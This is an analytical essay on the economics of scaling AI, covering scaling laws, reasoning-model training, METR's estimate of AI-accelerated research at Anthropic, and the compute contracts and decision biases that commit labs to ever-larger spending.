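The best-known case for building larger is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to build in what human experts knew. Their systems improved for a while and then stalled, and simpler methods that relied on search or learning overtook them once computers were fast enough.

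Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation. A method that looks extravagant when a project starts may be cheap a few years later, so researchers should prefer methods that can use whatever compute arrives. The argument gives less reason to buy that compute early. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times more computation each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for only about a fifth of that growth, and bigger budgets for the rest. A lab relying only on Sutton's argument could have kept its budget flat and waited almost seven years for a tenfold increase in compute.

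To justify paying for larger models sooner, labs needed some idea of what they would get. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave them an estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many small models and found that prediction error fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered much less. They advised labs to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a lab should train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much data.

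DeepMind, a rival lab, found that that advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues there trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests and scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

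### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token in unseen text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible error. A/N^a comes from having too few parameters, and B/D^b comes from having too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

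For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Gopher has a smaller parameter term, 0.05, but its shortage of training data raises the data term to 0.25 and the loss to 1.99.

Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, so a lab with a fixed budget can afford more parameters only by using less data. The best split is the one where moving a little compute either way no longer lowers the loss, which happens when

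a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

Combined with the compute budget C, this implies that the best number of parameters N grows as C^0.45 and the best amount of data D as C^0.55. The reducible error then falls as C^−0.154. With ten times more compute, a lab would use 2.8 times more parameters and 3.5 times more data, and the reducible error would fall by about 30% (10^−0.154 is about 0.70).

Scaling Chinchilla up in this way would cut its reducible error from about 0.25 to 0.17, but its total loss would fall only 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times more compute. This is close to the hundredfold increase that OpenAI historically made with each whole-numbered GPT model, so each generation roughly halved the reducible error. The next halving would take about 90 times more compute again and remove half as much error.

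The constants in the Chinchilla scaling law are less certain than their reported precision implies. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024 and got somewhat different values, which imply that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove, by about a third. Under both fits, a lab can forecast the return on more compute quite well, and the return diminishes.

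### Does a small drop in error matter?

Customers don't pay for lower loss, so the case for scale also needs a link between loss and ability. A 4% drop in loss could matter a great deal, because loss is an average over every token, including many that are easy to guess, and a model could improve mainly on the rare tokens where it has to follow an argument. An ideal observer could tell the larger model in the Chinchilla example from the smaller one with 95% confidence after only about 36 tokens of text, according to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues use. The loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla was smaller still, yet Chinchilla scored 7 points higher on MMLU.

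Long tasks can magnify a small improvement. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the task without an error 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. That roughly triples the number of finished tasks, which might be what a customer notices.

By the same reasoning, a drop in loss can be worth very little. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, rising slowly, then quickly, then flattening near the top. A lab on the flat part gains almost nothing from another tenfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that as models grow, they master narrower and less common abilities, some of which few people may need. Labs cannot tell from the scaling laws which of these effects will be larger for the next model, so they have had to build it to find out.

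### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

Ilya Sutskever, who had made OpenAI's first case for scale in emails in 2017, became the most prominent doubter. He had left OpenAI by December 2024, when he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that compute was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. He suggested agents, synthetic data and more compute at inference as possible ways to keep improving AI.

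Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites press reports that the latest big pretraining runs had disappointed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Caputo also gives one estimate of the world's stock of text, about 300 trillion tokens, and says leading models used around 15 trillion. By the Chinchilla formula, twenty times more data would be enough for roughly 240 times more compute, or more than three years of compute growing fivefold a year. On those numbers, text was not about to run out, so if labs were already struggling, good text may have been much scarcer than text in general, or the runs may have gone wrong for other reasons.

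OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest pretrained model up to then, in February 2025. Sam Altman praised its "magic", but it cost $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 10 times the price. *GPT 4.5*, online notes that compare these prices, calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

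GPT-5 followed that August, and OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that, until late 2024, labs typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.

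OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, training data and time. Rivals were already ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would also have been hard to run on the chips OpenAI had. Josh You estimates in Transformer that it would have used about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

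OpenAI made GPT-5's training run smaller when a different use of compute gave better results. Habit alone would have made the run another hundred times larger, so this is good evidence that OpenAI was still weighing its options. But its estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

*GPT-5*, an assessment from the time of the model's release, describes a consensus among reviewers that the model was an incremental improvement. They were probably comparing it with models from a few months earlier. When Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, it found dramatic gains on the benchmarks of the day, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

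### A lead that shrinks

In July 2025 Gundlach and colleagues at MIT made a more general argument, accepting the scaling laws and asking what those laws imply for a lab that far outspends everyone else. In their model, a leader and a "meek" developer both start with $1,000 for training. The meek developer never raises its budget, while the leader multiplies its own by 3.57 every year. Each year, both also gain a factor of 1.4 from cheaper chips and a factor of 2.8 from better algorithms.

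The leader's effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year and the meek developer's about 3.9-fold. Both developers' losses approach the same minimum, so the leader's advantage widens and then narrows. With the paper's constants, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By the tenth year the gap has shrunk to about 0.09, although the leader is spending around $340 million per run and the meek developer $1,000. With the exponent from the 2020 scaling laws, returns diminish more slowly and the gap peaks after about ten years.

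This result assumes that everyone gets the same algorithmic improvements, that everyone trains on the same kind of data, and that loss is a fair measure of what matters. Labs try hard to prevent the first by keeping their methods secret. Gundlach and colleagues themselves question the second, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach models skills that ordinary human text does not contain. Their empirical evidence is also mixed. The best models within a fixed price range have been catching up with the best models overall, but among models with a fixed number of parameters the gap looks constant or even growing.

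The paper is still a useful correction to the case for building larger. Sutton and the scaling laws give reasons to expect a larger model to be better, but a lab's business plan also depends on that model staying better than cheap alternatives for long enough to recover its cost. The paper's model implies that a lab can keep a lead in loss only for a limited time, even if it keeps raising its budget.

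### Reinforcement learning and the models of 2026

Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI published its pretraining losses, he published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that loss is still an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it does not measure any of what the model later gains from reinforcement learning.

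OpenAI's models show how large those gains can be. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the models' approximate losses beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. These losses are on a different scale from the Chinchilla numbers.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
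| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of the progress in those years came from outside pretraining.

The table also suggests that GPT-4.5 was better than its reputation. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run seems to have produced a real improvement. But OpenAI's reasoning training produced a larger improvement at lower cost. GPT-4.5 mainly showed that OpenAI had found a more efficient way to improve its models, although many people in 2025 took it as a sign that scaling had stopped working.

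Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of the four measures it tested. On those three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models. The fourth, an index built from unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

By one estimate, labs were increasing their reasoning-training compute tenfold every four months. Epoch AI calculated in September 2025 that they could sustain this pace for little more than a year. After that, tripling post-training compute would mean nearly tripling the whole compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs and that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

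Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, has the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4×10^26 FLOP. That is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, the previous record holder. Josh You had not expected a run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, and Astra came close to that size a few months early. Epoch AI has no estimate for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest, so another lab may have trained a larger model.

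But McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, many far less. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, he said these included models that had advanced the frontier. If so, Anthropic has at least sometimes reached the frontier with less than a ninth of Astra's training compute.

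McCandlish said "most", though, and the exceptions could be the models that matter here. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest families, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November. 机器之心 also describes an unreleased Anthropic model from that month with a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and a score well above Fable 5.2's. Better pretraining evidently still helped, but Anthropic has not disclosed whether the improvement came from more compute or better methods.

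### Faster research at Anthropic

A lab can also use compute to run AI systems that do its research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much this was speeding up the company's progress. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

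METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate on AECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

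According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. This is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. (The secrecy is also a problem for the MIT model's assumption that everyone gets the same algorithms.)

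The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation for the speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This would fit METR's lower figure for all labs together, and METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. But Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, which is slight evidence of a second acceleration.

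Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR is right about the pace of progress doubling, AI must be helping researchers far more than the doubling suggests. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats progress as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are methods that get more out of each operation. If the two had contributed equally before, multipliers would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace while training compute kept growing at the same rate.

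Finding those multipliers takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is close to her estimate, though people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

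Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the acceleration came from compute used for research. On this account, METR's finding that the extra progress came from something other than training compute nearly supports the case for building larger, although it might seem to weaken it. Tadepalli starts from the same point that researchers and experiments need each other, so a lab whose researchers suddenly produce ideas much faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this extra research compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

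His calculation assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Quadrupling effective labour then makes progress 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling research compute as well makes it four times as fast. The objection works only if Anthropic's research compute grew faster than it had in METR's baseline period, since steady growth would already be part of the old pace. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company's total compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI, but that total includes the cost of serving customers.

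METR and Tadepalli disagree about how to divide the credit, but both give labs a reason they lacked in 2020 to want more compute. In 2020, the main scientific reason to buy chips was to train a larger model. By 2026, a lab could keep its training runs the same size and still expect to gain from running more AI researchers and more experiments. If the acceleration is real, a lab that keeps building for this reason is making a new choice rather than continuing out of momentum.

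### Can the belief make itself true?

Belief in scale can create some of its own evidence. Investors who believe in scale fund large clusters, chipmakers design chips for the neural networks that will run on them, and labs hire people who know how to train those networks. Large networks then improve faster than unfunded methods, which seems to prove the believers right.

Moore's law is the classic example of a trend sustained partly by the expectation that it would continue. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. By the 1990s the semiconductor industry was publishing detailed roadmaps that assumed progress would continue at about that pace. Equipment makers used them to decide what to develop, and chipmakers assumed that any company that missed the schedule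 would fall behind. Moore called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. But expectation alone could not keep the industry on schedule. Progress became slower and more expensive, and the international roadmap ended in 2016.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described another way success can mislead. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers had the main training method for neural networks and an effective design for recognising images by the end of the 1980s, but the networks lost the lottery at first because they ran too slowly. They won it after researchers moved them to graphics chips.

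Hooker worried that good new ideas would become harder to test fairly. As chips become more specialised for current networks, anything that doesn't fit them costs more to test. Her example was the capsule network, a design from Geoffrey Hinton's group that depended on operations graphics chips handled badly. The transformer's calculations, by contrast, run well in parallel on those chips. Sutton looked at much of the same history and saw general methods winning as compute grew. On Hooker's account, the kind of compute available also helped determine which methods won.

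Belief in scaling can reinforce itself and still be correct, because confidence brings in money for larger runs but doesn't affect how far the loss falls. If Hoffmann's formula had failed at larger sizes, labs would have lost their money however many people believed in it. Believers have also corrected one another, as when DeepMind showed that OpenAI's advice on data was wrong.

Hooker's argument counts more heavily against the claim that scaling neural networks is the best way to make progress. The scaling laws cover only one family of methods, so they cannot show how a rival family would have done with similar investment. Sutton's examples support the claim a little, because in each one the rival methods got years of serious effort before they lost.

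The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have now published show that pretraining has continued to improve. But both companies plotted loss against time. To check the scaling laws at the frontier, outsiders would also need to know the training compute behind each point, so they could tell how much of the progress came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

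## How do computing contracts commit a lab in advance?

A lab that decides to get ten times more compute will wait years for most of it. Other companies have to make the chips, build the data centres and supply the electricity, and few of them will start until the lab has promised to pay. By the time the compute arrives, the lab may want less of it or have a different use for it, but it still owes the money.

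Computing contracts are easier to quantify than the other pressures that might keep a lab scaling. Anthropic had to disclose its contracts when it prepared to go public in the autumn of 2026, and they came to about $900 billion.

### Why labs buy years ahead

Epoch AI estimates that the wait for computing power grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in the size of the order. A lab can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Projects of $10–30 billion take two to three years, partly because a site that size may need its own power plant. Beyond that, the constraint is chip factories, which take about two years to upgrade substantially and four to five to build.

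A determined company can beat these times, as xAI did when it built the first Colossus in 122 days. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion, a Meta site of more than 1.5 gigawatts.

Labs now sign electricity contracts on a similar timescale. According to 金融界's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元 计划斥资超300亿美元建数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI has contracted with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, to be delivered between 2028 and 2032, for a $20 billion data-centre project called Camellia. That is about three times what the world's largest AI data centre drew in November 2026, and OpenAI had to decide on the amount up to six years before delivery.

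Computing capacity costs more if a lab waits until it is certain of needing it. Anthropic ran short of compute in the third quarter of 2026 and bought $5.0 billion worth at short notice. The company said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The purchase and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

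A lab without a long contract may also find no computing power available to rent. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are hyperscalers (companies that own very large data centres and rent out computing power). These companies also build AI products, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors they could put their own needs first.

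Buying too much is also dangerous. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much would leave Anthropic without the revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten. Such a policy should produce a shortage when demand is strong, so the shortage of 2026 is some evidence that Anthropic followed it. The shortage also suggests that Anthropic had not bought far more than it could use.

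### What a lab signs

The strictest common arrangement is a take-or-pay commitment, under which the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses what it bought. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the terms of Anthropic's three largest. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, termed a true-up in the contracts. Microsoft delivers its capacity in blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block Microsoft fails to deliver. Otherwise Anthropic can leave these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it.

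Anthropic also leases chips, through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic rents the chips inside for five years. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion before interest. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that, by the company's own description, Anthropic secures the data-centre space early but puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This works much like an option, a right to buy later without a duty to do so. The building takes longest, so Anthropic commits to that first and keeps some freedom over the chips, which are the most expensive part.

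The least binding contracts let a lab leave by giving notice. From May to October 2026, Anthropic signed several deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites. After an initial period, either company can end the deals with 90 days' notice.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google | Sean |
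| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon | Sean |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach, or tranche by tranche if Microsoft does not deliver | Sean |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Forlini, Cape Fear Advisors |

The Amazon figure is a minimum commitment, while the similar SpaceX figure is a maximum that can be reached only if neither company ends the contract early.

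### What makes up Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Press reports of the company's total commitments varied widely. Forlini reported $542–567 billion on the first day. In another Fortune article that afternoon, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reported at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The amendments gave official totals of $895.4 billion and then $900.9 billion.

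That total combines purchase commitments and leases, including some that Anthropic signed after the end of September. Nearly all of it is for compute and the infrastructure around it. The payments are spread over many years, so the total is neither a current debt nor an annual bill. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

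Not all of it is firm, either. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic classed about $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total at that time, as either cancellable or dependent on something that had not yet happened. As Cape Fear Advisors explain, a supplier may still need financing, a site or a regulator's approval. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda disappears if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. But only $4.3 billion of the uncertain money was due by September 2027, so Anthropic can avoid little of what it owes in the coming year, though more of what it owes after that.

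The near-term payments are large enough to commit Anthropic to growth. The $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months is about 1.8 times its annual rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026 (about $39 billion). From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the scheduled amounts average about $117 billion a year, three times that rate. Payments differ somewhat from accounting expenses, and the later years contain most of the conditional contracts. Still, even if Anthropic stopped signing new deals now, its compute would probably keep growing fast for at least another year.

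Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That would cover less than two months of the next year's compute payments. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spends, which passes some of the risk on to them.

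Anthropic can pay for now. The $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Sean counts $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, before the share sale. Meeting later commitments will be harder. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments, but it also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

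Computing contracts give Anthropic an added reason to keep its models competitive. Customers who can leave at short notice will probably do so if a rival's model is much better. But the contracts create pressure to earn more revenue, not specifically to build a larger model. Anthropic could also respond with lower prices, better software or a cheaper model that does the same work. The pressure leads to bigger training runs only if the models they produce sell better than these alternatives.

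### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know much less about what it owes. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks signed compute contracts at face value. In November 2026 it listed $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, with Microsoft third at $70.9 billion. Three-quarters of OpenAI's total is with Oracle, at about $300 billion, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, at $250 billion from an October 2025 agreement.

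The ledger lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and none of OpenAI's. The terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are secret, so some of them may also be non-cancellable.

OpenAI's public spending plans have changed much more than firm contracts would. In November 2025 Sam Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate plan. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the projection rose by a quarter in July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from the same month with a higher figure, $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

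The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods, so the drop between them may not be a cut. If OpenAI had planned to spend $1.4 trillion over eight years, with spending rising 25% each year, the first five years would have accounted for about $580 billion. On that assumption, OpenAI cut almost nothing in February and only stopped talking about the last three years. With faster growth, the first five years would have accounted for less than that. With slower growth, they would have accounted for more, and the $600 billion figure would be a real cut.

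The rise in July is also uncertain. Stan warns that the two totals may not count the same things, because only the July total explicitly included infrastructure. This could also explain why two July figures are more than $100 billion apart. But the $750 billion forecast, which 金融界 describes as spending on cloud services, reflected new agreements with cloud companies. At least part of the increase therefore came from the lab deciding to buy more, within months of telling investors that the target had come down.

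OpenAI probably could not have replaced Altman's $1.4 trillion figure with $600 billion so easily if the full amount had been under contract. A year later, AIStockWire's ledger lists deals worth only about half of Altman's figure. The ledger may have missed some deals, but much of the original sum was probably planned rather than contracted, so announced totals are poor evidence that a lab has no choice but to spend the money.

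They can still create obligations for other people. Oracle has borrowed heavily and sold shares to build for OpenAI. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle said on 20 November 2026 that it had all the money it needed to fulfil the contract. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete, and it expected the first racks of new Nvidia chips at its next gigawatt-scale site within weeks. Once Oracle has spent the money, it needs OpenAI as a customer about as much as OpenAI needs the computers. The July presentation forecast OpenAI's revenue at roughly $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030. If the 2030 forecast proves far too high, Oracle may do better to accept new terms than to insist on the old ones.

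### How a signed contract changes the next decision

A take-or-pay contract can change what a lab does even if its managers are sensible. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion a year for computing capacity, and 40% of that capacity is idle. Its researchers propose a year-long training run that would use all the idle capacity and produce results worth $2 billion to the lab.

Before signing the contract, the lab would have refused to do the run, because it needs $4 billion of capacity and is worth $2 billion.

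After signing, the lab owes the $4 billion whatever it decides, so its decision should now depend on the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the capacity. If the lab can resell the idle capacity for only $1 billion, it gives up $1 billion to get a result worth $2 billion, so it should approve the run. It still loses $2 billion on that part of the contract, but it would have lost $3 billion by reselling.

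Now suppose customers would pay the full $4 billion for the same capacity. The lab would give up $4 billion to gain $2 billion if it trained the model, so it decides not to train it, as it would have before signing.

| Situation | What the lab gives up for the run | What the run is worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing | $4 billion | $2 billion | Refuse |
| After signing, idle capacity resells for $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Approve |
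| After signing, customers pay full price | $4 billion | $2 billion | Refuse |

The contract therefore affects only projects worth between the resale price and the original price, here $1 billion to $4 billion. When the resale price is as high as the original price, there are no such projects, and the contract gives the lab no added reason to choose a larger run.

By that measure the push was weak in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic was short of compute and paying extra for more. Oracle said in September that customers were renewing contracts on four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. A lab with spare capacity could probably have recovered most of what it paid, either by renting the chips out or by serving more customers. Oracle had an interest in advertising strong demand, but Anthropic, a buyer, was describing the same shortage.

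The danger is that if demand for AI falls, many labs will have idle chips at the same time, and the resale price will collapse just when they most want to resell. Training runs that would not have been worth their full price will then seem worthwhile, because the labs must pay for the chips anyway. Take-or-pay contracts explain little of the growth so far, because labs had other uses for almost everything they bought, but they could explain a great deal if the largest training runs continued through a downturn.

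The effect also ends when the contract expires. The lab then has to decide whether to pay the full $4 billion again, and a sensible lab would not do that for a run worth $2 billion. Take-or-pay terms can explain why a lab fills the capacity it has, but not why it signs for more.

### Escalation of commitment

One possible reason is that the people in charge can't admit a mistake. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they were the ones who chose it.

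The standard experiment comes from Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company with two divisions. Half chose which division should receive $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that a previous executive had already chosen. Staw told some students in each group that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and others that it had done badly. He then asked them all to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

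Students who had made the original choice and then received bad news gave that division $13.07 million on average, compared with $9.43 million from students who received the same bad news about someone else's choice. After good news, the averages were $9.18 million for students who had made the choice and $8.35 million for those who had not.

After bad news, the students who had made the choice themselves gave the division $3.64 million more than those who had not. Giving more to a struggling division can be reasonable because it may need the money, but that reason applied equally to both groups. After good news, the difference was only $0.83 million. So people seem to escalate mainly when they have a failure of their own to explain.

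Students dividing imaginary money face a very different decision from a board approving a data centre. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, pooled about 35 years of research and found that, on average, people escalated more when they were responsible for the initial decision, and also when they had already put more into the project. In a 1997 study that followed 132 Californian banks over nine years, Staw and two colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. Banks were more willing to write off bad loans after senior managers had left.

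Escalation and the take-or-pay effect can look identical from outside, because in both cases a lab continues something it would not have started. They differ in how the lab responds to a better offer. In the example above, a sensible lab drops the training run once customers will pay $4 billion for the capacity. A lab whose leaders are escalating continues the run, because dropping it would mean admitting that the plan was wrong. They might also sign another contract after the first one had paid badly, and the need to use capacity already under contract cannot justify that.

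Outsiders rarely see the offers that labs turn down. They also cannot easily repeat the bank study, because the leaders who made the original bets still run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Their continued leadership meets one of the two conditions in Staw's experiment. The other condition is bad news, which the labs have mostly not had. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose 47% in a single quarter, so its leaders have no failure to defend.

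Two cases offer a partial test of escalation. After GPT-4.5 disappointed, OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, which is the opposite of escalation. After Llama 4 disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg promised hundreds of billions of dollars for compute. Meta's case fits escalation better, because the leader responsible increased spending after bad news. But Zuckerberg also gave the work to a new lab, which amounted to admitting that something was wrong, and fear of falling behind would explain the increase just as well.

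### How firmly the contracts hold

A lab can be bound to pay far less than the headline figure for a computing deal. Under the terms Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the full-term total in its headline, but Anthropic's payments over a three-month notice period would come to only $3.75 billion.

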